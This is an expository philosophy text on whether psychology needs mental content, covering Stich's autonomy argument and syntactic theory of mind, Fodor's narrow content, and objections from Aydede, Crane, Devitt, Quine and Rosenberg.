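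### Twin Earth and the autonomy argument

Stich's argument from duplicates doesn't depend on his analysis of belief reports. It uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like our own. People there fill their baths with a liquid they call "water", but it is XYZ, not H₂O. Some people on Earth have duplicates there who match them atom for atom and have led parallel lives. An Earthling uses "water" to refer to H₂O, while his duplicate uses it to refer to XYZ.

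In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (first published in 1991), Stich (2011) imagines a duplicate of himself who says "Eisenhower played golf". The duplicate has never had anything to do with the American president, so his belief is about another statesman, on his own planet. If the president played golf and the other statesman did not, Stich's belief is true and his duplicate's is false, even though their brains are exactly alike.

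In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich uses cases of this kind to argue roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists should explain behaviour only by properties that exact physical duplicates must share.
2. Exact physical duplicates need not share the property of believing that Eisenhower played golf.
3. So psychologists should not explain behaviour by the property of believing that Eisenhower played golf.

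The argument extends to many other beliefs, including beliefs about oneself, where and when one is, other people, and natural substances. Suppose someone built an exact replica of Stich this morning. Both would say that they had once tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, but only Stich would be right, since the replica has never tasted any wine. Or suppose someone froze Stich, stored him in Iceland for a century or two, and then thawed him unchanged. He would still believe that there were strawberry farms nearby, but his belief, which used to be true, would now be false.

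Stich argues that we expect psychological laws about beliefs mainly because so many everyday explanations that cite beliefs seem true. If most of these explanations cite properties that couldn't appear in any law, we have much less reason to expect such laws, though Stich doesn't claim to have proved that there are none.

Stich supports the principle about duplicates, which he calls the principle of psychological autonomy, partly by appealing to the difference between knowledge and belief. If Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, he may know this, or he may have heard it from someone who was guessing. He believes it in either case and writes the same answer, so a psychologist can explain the answer without asking whether he knows it. Stich thinks explanatory psychology can likewise ignore everything else that depends on a person's history or surroundings. He had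 never met a psychologist who didn't find the principle obvious.

The claim that duplicates can differ in what they believe rests on the further assumption that beliefs with different truth values are different beliefs. Stich admits in an appendix that we do not always count beliefs this way. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, we can naturally say that they have the same belief, although they can't both be right. Stich therefore limits his argument to accounts on which a belief relates a person to something, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. Some critics still object that everyday psychology is inconsistent about whether beliefs with different truth conditions must differ in content. Others deny that duplicates' beliefs have different truth conditions.

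A more literal-minded objection is that human bodies contain water, so nobody on a planet without H₂O could be an exact duplicate of anyone on Earth. Stich answers by choosing a substance that isn't normally found inside people.

### Must duplicates be psychologically alike?

Content that can differ between duplicates is called broad content. It depends partly on a person's surroundings, history or community. Tyler Burge, whose work did much to establish the role of the community, accepts that content is broad and concludes that the autonomy principle is false. Egan explains in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that, on Burge's view, features of people's physical and social surroundings can matter to psychology even when they make no difference to those people's internal physical states.

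Stich uses an example, partly inspired by Burge, to show how a community can affect the content of a belief. He supposes that what Americans call "chicory" the British call "endive", and vice versa. An American and an Englishman have both heard that "chicory" is bitter, and neither knows anything else about it. Their inner states could be just alike, but the American's belief is about chicory and the Englishman's is about the vegetable Americans call endive.

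Fodor defends the autonomy principle by arguing that psychology sorts states by their causal powers, and that these powers depend only on what happens inside the body. One objection is that duplicates' requests can have different effects, since the man on Earth gets H₂O when he asks for "water" and his duplicate gets XYZ. Fodor replies that we must compare the two men in the same surroundings. If the duplicate came to Earth, his request would get him H₂O too. *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism* discusses this test in detail.

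This defence seems to rule out categories that other sciences use. A planet has to orbit a star, so an exact duplicate of the Earth drifting alone through space would not be a planet, but astronomers can still use the category. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that Fodor's reasoning either fails to rule out broad content or rules out every relational property, including many that scientists need. Egan also rejects such general arguments that psychology must ignore a thinker's surroundings, though she thinks it probably will.

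Baker seems to be right that a general principle about causes can't settle the matter, because much depends on what a psychologist is trying to explain. If she wants to explain why a man's arm moved towards a glass, she can probably ignore whether the glass held H₂O or XYZ, since his duplicate's arm would have moved in the same way. But an explanation of how people come to know about the things around them has to take account of what those things are. The autonomy principle is plausible for the first kind of explanation, but Stich needs it for all explanations of behaviour.

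### Narrow content

In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor accepts both the autonomy principle and the claim that exact physical duplicates can differ in what they believe, as we ordinarily describe beliefs. But he thinks psychologists can use a different kind of content, narrow content, which such duplicates must share.

Stich had considered a simpler version of this idea in 1978. An opponent might say that an ordinary belief is a purely inner belief plus some relation to what the belief is about. Stich agreed that duplicates share an inner state. But because that state can go with different truth values in different people, he doubted that it could refer to or represent anything, and he thought that a state that did neither was not a belief.

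Fodor's proposal is more exact. He treats narrow content as a mathematical function that takes a context as input and gives a broad content as output. The context is roughly the surroundings in which a person has the thought, and the broad content fixes the conditions under which the thought is true.

For example, suppose that in 1700 a man on Earth hears from someone he trusts that lizards dissolve in water, and believes it. His duplicate on Twin Earth hears the same words and believes them too. If *f* is the narrow content of the thought they share, then:

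- *f*(Earth) = the condition that lizards dissolve in H₂O;
- *f*(Twin Earth) = the condition that lizards dissolve in XYZ.

The man on Earth is wrong because no lizards dissolve in H₂O, but his duplicate is right because, in Stich's story, some lizards dissolve in XYZ. Their thoughts still have the same narrow content, *f*, because each thought would have had the other's truth condition in the other man's surroundings. Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if they would have the same truth condition as each other in any given context, not just in these two.

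The function *f* is neither true nor false, but it gives a truth condition once we supply a context. Similarly, we can't say whether the sentence "It is raining here" is true until we know where the speaker is. Fodor says in some places that narrow contents can't be true or false, and in others that they can be, relative to a context.

Many people are suspicious of narrow content because there seems to be no way to say what it is. The two men share neither the belief that lizards dissolve in H₂O nor the belief that lizards dissolve in XYZ. Stich defends Fodor on this point by introducing the expression "believes that [*p*]", with square brackets, which applies to everyone who believes that *p* and to all their exact duplicates. Both men therefore believe that [lizards dissolve in H₂O]. The new expression is as clear as the ordinary "believes that *p*", and psychologists could use it to state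 laws.

Stich's bracket notation has a consequence that may look odd. In an imaginary country, southerners make pots from aluminium and northerners make them from molybdenum, which they call "aluminium". Two men named Sam, one in each region, are exact duplicates who know almost nothing about metals. Both say "Pots are typically made of aluminium". The southerner believes that pots are made of aluminium, and the northerner believes that they are made of molybdenum. But in the bracket notation, each of them believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich sees nothing wrong with this, because the brackets are meant to leave out any differences between what duplicates believe.

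### Does narrow content lose generalisations?

Stich himself objects that narrow content groups together states that work in different ways. He assumes, as Fodor does, that the mind is a kind of computer and its processes respond only to the formal or syntactic properties of its states. He sorts states by their narrow causal roles, a scheme he calls "fat syntax". Exact duplicates have states with the same causal links, so this scheme, like narrow content, satisfies the autonomy principle. But Stich argues that the two schemes sort states very differently.

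His main example is Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf. She and Stich would each believe that there was a fat cat in the room if someone they trusted told them so. Their beliefs would have the same broad content, and therefore the same bracketed content. But Stich could also have formed his belief by seeing or hearing the cat, which Keller could not do. The two states have very different causal links to stimuli, so they do not share a fat syntax.

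Some people also reason much better than others, drawing many valid inferences from their beliefs and few invalid ones. We usually say that good and bad reasoners can share a belief, even though it leads them to different conclusions. If the laws of thought describe how a state actually interacts with others, they must distinguish these cases, and laws about narrow content can't. Stich adds that narrow content has all the vagueness of everyday content, because it starts from everyday belief reports and only extends them to duplicates.

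The philosopher Kenneth Taylor replied that the example of Keller works only because Stich relies on his brackets. On Fodor's definition, thoughts that have the same truth condition in our surroundings might have different truth conditions elsewhere. In a place where the animals that look like cats are not the ones that feel like cats, Stich's thought might be about one kind of animal and Keller's about the other. Their thoughts would then have different narrow contents, but Stich's objection requires the contents to be the same.

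Stich answers that it is unclear what counts as a context. He asks whether being in Keller's context would require having her disabilities or having lived her life. He also sees no reason to expect that Fodor's functions would sort states the way causal roles do. If the functions are sensitive to the difference between him and Keller, they may also be sensitive to much smaller differences between people. Then perhaps only exact duplicates would share a narrow content, and psychologists could say very little with it.

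This is a good reply to Fodor if he wants the laws of a computational mind to be laws about narrow content. Nobody has shown that the two ways of sorting states coincide, and the example of Keller suggests that on any simple account they don't. But Stich wants a stronger conclusion. Fodor said that a psychology would support folk psychology if it described states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely conform to the generalisations of folk psychology. Stich concludes that the states of a computational psychology would have causal powers but would probably not meet the other two conditions.

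At most, his argument shows that folk psychology's generalisations leave things out, not that they would be largely false. Suppose that Keller and Stich both want to keep away from cats. If each comes to believe that there is a fat cat in the room, each will tend to leave, however the belief came about. A single folk-psychological generalisation is true of both people. A psychologist who classified their beliefs separately because they perceive cats differently would need two laws, and would miss what the cases have in common.

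Stich's complaint about functions that divide states too finely can also be made against his own scheme. People differ in eyesight and reasoning ability, so hardly any two have states with exactly the same causal links. Stich requires only that the links be basically the same, but then someone has to decide how much difference to allow. Aydede argues that sorting by causal role therefore has the same faults Stich finds in sorting by content.

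*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) describes Fodor's later view, on which content is information and consists in a relation between the brain and the world. If the computational processes in the head respond only to syntax, he has to explain how they could keep track of content that depends on things outside it.

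## Classifying belief states by causal role and syntax

If the processes in a person's head respond only to the syntax of her inner states, psychologists may be able to describe those processes without mentioning content. Stich developed this idea in his 1983 book as the syntactic theory of mind. It is a proposal about the form that theories of reasoning and decision-making should take, rather than such a theory itself. Stich thought that the computational psychology of the 1970s and early 1980s already had this form, even though Fodor and others described it as a psychology of contentful states.

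### Three ways to match states in two heads

A psychologist whose laws cover more than one person needs a rule for deciding when two people are in the same state. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* considers matching states by physical shape, by content and by narrow causal role.

Otto's inner screen shows "It's raining" when snow falls, so his case rules out classifying beliefs by the shape of their inner inscriptions. It doesn't help us choose between matching by content and matching by causal role, because both group his inscription with other people's beliefs about snow. To choose, we need cases like that of Tom and Dick, who have beliefs about two different Ikes. Fodor expected the two rules to agree almost everywhere, but Stich thought they often disagree. He thought inner sentences matched by content were a good first approximation to what people ordinarily mean by beliefs, but that a mature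 science would have no use for them. In his view, the science needs states matched by causal role, which are not beliefs in the ordinary sense.

He therefore introduces the terms "B-state" and "D-state" for states roughly analogous to beliefs and desires, respectively. He defines both by what they do, without asking whether they have content.

### States, formulas and laws

To build a syntactic theory, a psychologist first constructs formulas from simple symbols by fixed rules, as in a logic textbook, and gives them no meaning. She then supposes that each person has inner states that help produce behaviour, and that some scheme pairs these states with formulas. Finally, she writes laws about the states, using the formulas to pick them out. In Stich's summary, causal relations among the states mirror formal relations among the formulas.

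The pairing of states with formulas can differ from person to person. The psychologist claims only that, for each person, some pairing makes the laws true. The same formula might be paired with one pattern of neural activity in Anna's brain and a quite different pattern in Ben's.

She needs laws that link sensory stimulation to B-states, laws that link B-states and D-states to one another, and laws that link these states to bodily movements. Stich gives this example of a law linking inner states: for any formulas *X* and *Y*, someone who has a B-state paired with *X*→*Y* and comes to have one paired with *X* will come to have one paired with *Y*. Like most laws in psychology, it holds only when other things are equal.

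Numbers could also pick out states, but they would be much less convenient. The psychologist would need a separate law for every inference, such as "states 12 and 40 cause state 7". Because formulas have structure, one law covers all inferences of the same pattern, including those nobody has drawn yet.

### A worked example

Suppose a simple creature has a B-state labelled *P*→*Q* and a D-state labelled *R*. Three laws apply to it:

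1. A certain pattern of vibration at the ear, *s*₁, causes a B-state labelled *P*.
2. For any formulas *X* and *Y*, B-states labelled *X* and *X*→*Y* together cause a B-state labelled *Y*.
3. A B-state labelled *Q* and a D-state labelled *R* together cause the movement *b*₁, in which the right arm stretches forward.

When the vibration reaches the creature's ear, it gets a B-state labelled *P*, by law 1. This state and the one labelled *P*→*Q* then cause a B-state labelled *Q*, by law 2. By law 3, the arm stretches forward. We can also predict what would happen in other circumstances. Without the state labelled *P*→*Q*, the vibration would still produce the state labelled *P*, but the arm would stay still. Without the D-state, the creature would still get the state labelled *Q* but would do nothing.

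So far the formulas have no meaning. Here are two ways to give them one:

| Label | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | The kettle is whistling | The kettle is silent |
| *P*→*Q* | If the kettle is whistling, the water is hot | If the kettle is silent, the water is cold |
| *Q* | The water is hot | The water is cold |
| *R* | I have a hot drink | I have a cold drink |

On the first reading, the creature concludes that the water is hot and reaches out because it wants a hot drink. On the second, it concludes that the water is cold and reaches out because it wants a cold one. The readings can't both be right, because the state labelled *P* would be true on one exactly when it was false on the other. But the predictions are the same on both, because we derived them without using either reading.

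We could even read the arrow as "or". The creature would then be inferring "the water is hot" from "the kettle is whistling or the water is hot" and "the kettle is whistling", which is invalid. So how we read the formulas affects whether the creature reasons well, but not what it does next.

If *s*₁ usually comes from whistling kettles, most people will prefer the first reading, but kettles are part of the creature's surroundings and don't appear in the three laws. The example shows that we can predict the creature's movements without knowing what its states are about, but not that they are about nothing. Crane (1990) makes this point in *The Language of Thought* by distinguishing two ways syntax could be independent of meaning. Syntax is *descriptively* independent if we can describe it without mentioning meaning, and *conceptually* independent if a system could have syntax and no meaning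 at all. Fodor, who believes in content, accepts descriptive independence. He thinks it must be possible to give a complete causal account of thought without mentioning what any thought is about.

### Defining the states by their roles

The laws in the example use the terms "B-state" and "D-state", which we have so far explained only by comparison with beliefs and desires. Aydede shows how to define them without that comparison, by a method he takes from the philosopher Brian Loar. First we write the whole theory as one long sentence:

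T[*s*₁, *s*₂, …, B(δ₁), B(δ₂), …, D(δ₁), D(δ₂), …, *b*₁, *b*₂, …]

The *s*'s are kinds of sensory stimulation, the *b*'s are kinds of movement, and the δ's are formulas. B maps each formula to the set of physical states that count as the B-state labelled by that formula. D does the same for D-states.

Next we replace B and D with variables, and say only that something fits:

(∃*f*)(∃*g*) T[*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *f*(δ₁), *f*(δ₂), …, *g*(δ₁), *g*(δ₂), …, *b*₁, *b*₂, …]

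In words, there are two functions, *f* and *g*, that make all the laws true. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. Lewis's detective did something similar when he introduced X, Y and Z only by what they had done. If exactly one pair of functions fits, then B is the function in the place of *f*, and D is the function in the place of *g*. Each formula δᵢ has its own place in the laws, and this place marks out a causal role, Fᵢ. We can therefore define each B-state as follows:

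B(δᵢ) = the set of physical states that have the role Fᵢ

For our creature, leaving aside any other inferences that law 2 allows, the result is that there are states *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* such that *s*₁ causes *w*, *w* and *x* together cause *y*, and *y* and *z* together cause *b*₁. The B-state labelled *Q* is whatever state is in the position of *y*, so we no longer need the letter *Q*.

The formulas are therefore only labels for causal roles. Nothing in the brain has to look like a formula or have parts that correspond to a formula's parts. Stich accepts this, and calls talk of sentences in the brain a convenient shorthand that his theory doesn't strictly require. Fodor's theory does require sentences in the brain, since he thinks thoughts are built out of recurring parts, as sentences are built out of words. Aydede points out that the syntactic theory of mind makes a much weaker claim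 about the brain than Fodor's theory does, although it is often described as Fodor's theory with the meaning taken out.

Loar used nearly the same method in 1982 for the opposite purpose. As a functionalist about content, he thought that a state has its content because of its causal role. He first labelled states with propositions, used these to state the laws, and then replaced the propositions with purely formal expressions. He hoped to explain what it is for a physical state to have content without taking content for granted. The finished theory would look almost exactly like one of Stich's, except that Loar tied perceptual beliefs to objects in the surroundings rather than to stimulation of the senses. We therefore can't tell from the structure of the theory whether someone has explained content or abandoned it.

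### Fat and skinny syntax

Stich holds that a state has its syntax because of how it interacts with other states, and that we would have no reason to assign it any syntax if it didn't interact in the right way. He therefore thinks it is misleading to picture a "belief box" in the head with formulas written inside, as people often do, because we couldn't discover a state's syntax just by looking at it closely.

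This leaves open which interactions count. Fat syntax, the scheme Stich set against Fodor's narrow content, counts all of a state's narrow causal links. Skinny syntax counts only its links to other inner states. Suppose a second creature is just like the first, except that a flash of light causes its B-state labelled *P*. The two creatures' *P*-states have the same skinny syntax but different fat syntax. Stich admits that his 1983 book was not always clear about this, but says he always meant fat syntax.

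### Does the theory describe syntax at all?

Crane argues that if there is a language of thought, it must have meaning as well as syntax. He allows that anyone can draw some shapes, make up rules for combining them and call the rules a syntax. But then a combination is well formed just because the inventor says so, whereas linguists have to discover which sentences of English are well formed. Noam Chomsky's view that we can study the grammar of a natural language separately from its meaning doesn't help Stich, because Chomsky is discussing languages that everyone agrees have meanings.

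A brain state has many properties, including chemical ones, and Crane asks what makes some of them syntactic. Suppose Alf believes that eggs are poisonous, sees an egg and decides not to eat it. For Fodor, the syntactic properties of Alf's states are those that explain how thoughts with these contents lead him to this decision. Stich can't appeal to content, so he might say instead that the syntactic properties are whichever ones appear in the laws of the finished theory.

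Crane replies that a railway would then have syntax too. He imagines someone studying Network South-East, a part of British Rail, in this way. A well-formed train has an engine and at least one carriage, and the timetable contains the laws. The 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is whatever train leaves Cambridge at 16.05 and arrives at 17.09, regardless of what it looks like. We can define each train by its role in the system, but it would be silly to conclude that the railway has a syntax. Crane thinks that without meaning we can't distinguish syntax from any other kind of causal structure.

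When Crane asks which *intrinsic* properties of a brain state are syntactic, he assumes that some are. Stich rejects this assumption because he thinks syntax is a matter of relations. The railway example still needs an answer, and there seems to be a good one. In our creature, a state labelled *X*→*Y* interacts with a state labelled *X* because of what their labels have in common, and a single law covers every such case. But whether the 16.05 delays another train depends on the tracks and the time, not on whether the two trains share a type of carriage. So we can distinguish the creature from the railway without saying what any of the creature's states mean.

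Crane may refuse to call this syntax, since the word comes from the study of languages that have meanings. But he agrees that the word isn't important. A psychologist could drop it and still classify states in exactly the same way, so the railway example shows at most that Stich chose a bad name.

Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, also objects to how people use the word "syntactic". He says that a symbol's *formal* properties are physical ones, such as its shape, while its *syntactic* properties depend only on its relations to other symbols. If a machine prints "Dad is cooking" twice, the two sentences have the same form but may differ in syntax, because Dad may be the cook in one and the food in the other. A symbol can also have a *narrow meaning*, which depends partly on its links to sensory stimulation and perhaps to behaviour.

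Devitt agrees that laws about how thoughts lead to other thoughts can be purely syntactic, even when the thoughts don't follow logically from one another. For example, there is evidence that people are bad at inferring "not *P*" from "if *P* then *Q*" and "not *Q*", and a law that they tend not to draw this inference would be syntactic. But he thinks laws about perception and action can't be purely syntactic. The sight of an echidna causes one thought and the sight of a platypus causes another, and we can't explain the difference only by how the thoughts are related to each other. We also have to say that one of them is linked to echidna-like stimulation. Devitt thinks philosophers overlook this because they treat inference as typical of everything the mind does.

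This is a convincing argument against a psychology that uses only skinny syntax, but fat syntax already includes the links to stimulation and behaviour. Aydede reports Devitt's further objection that anyone who classifies states by fat syntax is really describing their narrow meaning.

If so, Stich and Devitt would classify states in much the same way but disagree about whether they were classifying them by meaning. The disagreement matters because if fat syntax is a kind of meaning, a psychologist who adopts it has not given up meaning, and her work may pose little threat to folk psychology. But fat syntax is not content in the sense of a truth condition. Our creature's states have the same fat syntax on both readings in the table, though the readings give the state labelled *P* opposite truth conditions. Devitt thinks it is an open question whether meaning has to involve truth conditions.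 Someone who thinks it does could accept everything he says about perception and action and still hold that the classification ignores content.

### Can we match causal roles across people?

Aydede argues that causal roles are as vague as content, and as hard to match between people with very different beliefs, because general laws of inference do not give each state its own role.

Suppose our creature also has B-states labelled *M* and *N*, and only law 2 applies to them. If we swap the letters *M* and *N* in every label, all the laws are still true. More than one pair of functions therefore satisfies the Ramsey sentence, and we have failed to define the state labelled *M*. The states labelled *P* and *Q* avoid this problem only because *P* appears by name in a law about stimulation and *Q* in a law about movement.

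Most human beliefs have no such direct links. Stich himself says that no sensory stimulation typically causes the belief that Mozart was a freemason, and that his belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta doesn't cause him to do much. He was criticising functionalists about content, but Aydede sees no reason why this should be less true of B-states. Almost any stimulation might lead someone with the right background knowledge to think about horses.

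A syntactic theory therefore also needs specific laws about particular states. If we label states with English words for convenience, one such law might be that people who acquire the state labelled "Samantha is a cow" tend to acquire the one labelled "Samantha is an animal". Aydede thinks these would have to be real laws, not just reports of what people happen to think at the moment. They would also have to be true of everyone the theory covers, and there would have to be enough of them to give each state a role that no other state has.

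He argues that no set of laws is likely to meet all three. The best candidates for real laws reflect definitions, such as the law that people who think someone is a bachelor tend to think he is unmarried. But there are too few of these. The philosopher Ned Block points out that cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, so laws based on these definitions have the same pattern and can't distinguish thoughts about cats from thoughts about dogs.

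We could add laws based on common beliefs about the world, such as that tigers are dangerous or that stars are celestial objects. But these laws are not true of everyone. Some ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the heavens through which fire showed. If we keep adding laws until every state has a unique role, we will eventually need some that are true of only one person, such as someone convinced that all bachelors are neurotic.

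Stich's example of Mrs T shows the problem. He thinks his theory can cover her because, if she is told "If McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio", she will still conclude that he is buried in Ohio. That inference follows a general law like law 2. But she no longer concludes that McKinley is dead, so she no longer obeys one of the specific laws we would need to identify the state.

Stich's first reply is that a state needs to obey only a substantial number of the laws associated with a formula, not all of them. He admits that this makes the classification somewhat vague. Aydede answers that it could also make the classification wrong, since two different states might obey nearly all the same laws and differ only in a few important ones. Stich's second reply is that a state's label depends on what the state *would* do, not on which other states the person happens to have. His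 scheme does differ from everyday belief reports in this way, but the difference doesn't help with Mrs T if her illness has changed what the state would do.

A better reply would be to stop matching particular states across people. Stich requires only that for each person there is some pairing of states with formulas that makes the laws true. A psychologist could therefore claim that Mrs T and an ancient Greek astronomer both reason according to law 2 without claiming that they have any state in common. But the psychologist would have to give up laws about particular states, such as the law that people who think there is a tiger nearby tend to run away. Stich can't easily accept this, because he promised that syntactic theories would capture everything content-based theories do and more. The reply might still suit someone who only wanted a general theory of reasoning.

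Aydede's argument also doesn't answer one of Stich's complaints about content, that what a person counts as believing can depend on who is describing her, because the number of laws that two people's states share does not depend on the describer.

The argument is therefore an equally serious objection to Stich's version of content-blind classification and to Loar's account of content, since both match people's states by causal role. It does not count against content-blind schemes that don't do this. Aydede draws the stronger conclusion that psychologists must match states by content, because neither shape nor causal role works. He admits that he hasn't shown that content does work. If Stich were right that content doesn't work either, there would be no way to match states, and scientific psychology as we know it would be impossible. Aydede thinks psychology has been too successful for us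 to take that possibility seriously.

### Do psychologists need content to get started?

Aydede also argues that nobody could build a syntactic theory without using content. The expression "the B-state labelled *P*" doesn't refer to anything until we know most of the laws, but we can't discover the laws unless we can already identify the states they are about. In practice, psychologists use content to identify the states, by asking people what they believe or working it out from what they do.

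Stich could reply that we can use content to build the theory and then drop it once the theory is finished. Aydede gives two reasons why this won't work. If we start by sorting states by content, the vagueness that Stich objects to will carry over into the finished theory. And if the finished theory sorts states in the same way without using the word "content", it partly explains content rather than providing an alternative to it.

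Neither reason is conclusive. Chemists first recognised acids by their sour taste, and later found a better definition that didn't mention taste and didn't always match it. Psychologists might likewise correct their first classification as they learn more. Our creature shows that a complete list of a state's narrow causal links can leave its truth condition open, so a theory that describes only these links may not explain content. It isn't always necessary to start with content, either. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can identify its states by their voltage and position before she knows what any of them do. Aydede is probably right that psychologists who study people have to start with content, but it doesn't follow that their final theory has to include it.

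### What content-blind laws leave out

In 1989, Frances Egan disputed Stich's claim that syntactic theories can capture psychological generalisations that content-based theories can't. She also argued that content-based theories easily explain a large class of behavioural regularities that syntactic theories seem unable to explain at all.

An example of Crane's helps show why someone might think this. You can greet a friend by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements have almost nothing in common physically. According to Crane, they are all greetings because they are caused by states with some of the same contents. A psychologist who described only the movements would have no reason to group them together.

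She could try grouping them by their inner cause. Perhaps a single D-state, labelled *G*, helps to cause all four movements, and a greeting is any movement that *G* causes in the right way. Crane objects that this is circular, because we are supposed to identify D-states by what they cause. But the Ramsey sentence is designed to avoid this kind of circle. If we can describe each movement separately, we can define *G* by its links to all of them, and then use *G* to say what they have in common. So a syntactic theory can handle greetings better than Crane suggests.

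Speech is more difficult. People use sentences to say what they believe, and part of linguistics is about what those sentences mean. Stich doubts that psychologists should describe the speech they explain in terms of its meaning, but he doesn't say how else they should describe it. Crane thinks Stich would have to claim either that linguists should study only grammar and sounds or that there can be no science of language. Both claims seem hard to accept for the sake of a theory of mind.

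A further problem is explaining why people's actions succeed or fail. Crane compares Alf eating an egg with Alf making the same movements while he hallucinates one. Stich thinks psychologists should describe behaviour in a way that applies equally to exact physical duplicates, which would mean treating the two cases alike. But Alf eats something only in the first case. Similarly, if Sydney wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, she will probably get one if her belief is true, but probably not if it is false. A theory that explains only how her arm moves can't explain this difference.

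Stich would say that psychologists needn't explain it. He admits that they may not yet have the vocabulary to describe behaviour in his way, but says we shouldn't expect psychology to be easy. His reply depends on the autonomy principle, which is hard to defend once we ask how people get what they want.

Someone who rejects that principle could still avoid mentioning content by adding laws about the surroundings, such as that beer in the refrigerator reflects light in a certain way and that an arm reaching for it will usually come back holding a bottle. With enough laws like these, she could explain why Sydney got her beer and, in a similar way, why Alf got his egg. But she would miss what the two explanations have in common, which is that people with true beliefs about how to get what they want are more likely to get it, whatever they want and however they go about it. To state this generalisation,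 we need to say that beliefs can be true and desires can be satisfied. This is a good objection to any psychology that leaves out content, including Stich's.

Fodor thinks that the laws of psychology are about content, and that syntactic processes are the mechanism behind them. A content-blind theorist might object that if syntactic laws explain every movement, nothing is left for content to explain. Fodor responds with a good analogy. It is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, and this law is true even though the genetic mechanism behind it can be described without mentioning height.

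Devitt thinks the comparison fails for perception and action. A thought about a woman, Maggie, is about her partly because of its relation to Maggie herself, and relations among symbols in the head can't provide that. If he is right, syntax can't be the whole mechanism behind laws about content. This makes it harder to replace content with syntax, but believers in content must also explain how a brain state comes to be about Maggie at all. If no brain state is about anything, the generalisation about true beliefs and success may still be a useful way to talk, but it isn't literally true.

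## Whether anything in the nervous system has content

A psychologist can ignore content and still agree that it exists. Some philosophers argue that there is nothing for her to ignore, because no brain state has truth conditions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state has content only if something fixes the conditions under which it would be true or satisfied, so that it could also be false or unsatisfied.
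2. If a brain state has such conditions, some natural fact must fix them, such as what causes the state or what it correlates with.
3. No natural fact does this.
4. So no brain state has content.

Philosophers who want an account of the mind that fits natural science generally accept the first two premises, so the dispute is mostly about the third.

On the simplest theory of content, a brain state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this fails. Suppose you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper caused your cat-state, so the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper. But then you made no mistake, and neither does anyone else who seems to make one. The theory also assigns the wrong content to thoughts about absent things. If Mick's stories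 about his childhood dog remind Scott of his childhood cat, the theory implies that Scott's thought is partly about talk of dogs.

Correlation has similar problems. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that a state correlates with many things, often most strongly with the wrong ones. For example, his belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that he has been thinking about food than that there is milk. And if a state makes it likely that an eagle is overhead, it makes it at least as likely that an eagle or a crow is overhead.

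### Quine's rabbit

Quine's 1960 book *Word and Object* gave an early reason to doubt opponents of the third premise. Quine imagines a linguist who is studying an unknown language and hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She will probably translate it as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the same occasions. She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she has to decide which of the speaker's expressions means "the same". By adjusting her translation of that expression, she can make any of the three translations of "gavagai" fit his answer.

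Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation holds that rival translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers would ever do or say, with no further fact to make one of them right. The thesis threatens the content of beliefs as well as the meaning of words. If nothing settles whether a speaker means rabbits or stages of rabbits, it is hard to see what could settle which of them he believes is running past. Quine accepted that we need to talk about beliefs in daily life but saw no place for them in a strict description of reality. He asked of mental states, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism).

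Even if Quine is right about translation, his argument leaves the speaker's belief with a rough truth condition and rules out only a more exact one. On all three translations, what the speaker said is true if there is a rabbit there and false if there is nothing there at all. To conclude that the belief has no content, we would also have to assume that content must be exact.

### Rosenberg and the rat

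Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, argues that neuroscientists have found out how brains work, and that content plays no part in it. He begins with H.M., a patient who could no longer form many kinds of new belief after surgery destroyed his hippocampus. Research on H.M. inspired Eric Kandel to look for the molecular basis of memory, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2000. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared the 2014 prize for discovering cells in and around the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location and heading.

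By monitoring these cells in a rat, an experimenter can tell where the rat is without looking at it and predict which of two paths it will take. For long-term storage, the rat's brain repeats the same firing sequences about a hundred times faster, sometimes in reverse.

Rosenberg emphasises that neurons fire in much the same way throughout the brain. A cell that records location differs from one that records smell only in its connections and in when and how strongly it fires. In Duke Science & Society's *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*, he adds that the experimenters treat the firing as a map, but neither the rat nor any part of its brain does; the firing just drives the rat's behaviour. Rosenberg concludes that these states do for the rat exactly what beliefs are supposed to do, without being about anything. Since human brains have the same kinds of neurons,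 similarly arranged, he thinks the same is true of us.

The discoveries are real, but they don't support this conclusion. Nobody could learn what a written sentence means by studying the chemistry of the ink, and most people who believe in content think a brain state likewise has its content because of its relations to other things. These relations allow the experimenter to work out where the rat is.

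The fact that the rat never interprets its own neurons also doesn't show that they lack content. If a state had content only when something in the head interpreted it, the interpreter's states would need another interpreter, and so on without end. Shea describes how, when the same cells misrepresent the rat's position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and doesn't reach the food. Rosenberg needs to show that "misrepresent" is only a figure of speech here, and he can't do that with facts about how neurons are wired and when they fire.

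Many people would object that they can tell from their own experience that their thoughts are about things. Rosenberg discusses an example from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who ask us to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". The words sound like a meaningless list until we remember that "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow. Then we hear a sentence meaning that dogs that are followed by other dogs follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the content of our experience has changed. Rosenberg thinks that different mental images pass through our minds the second time, and that nothing about an image makes it an image *of* something.

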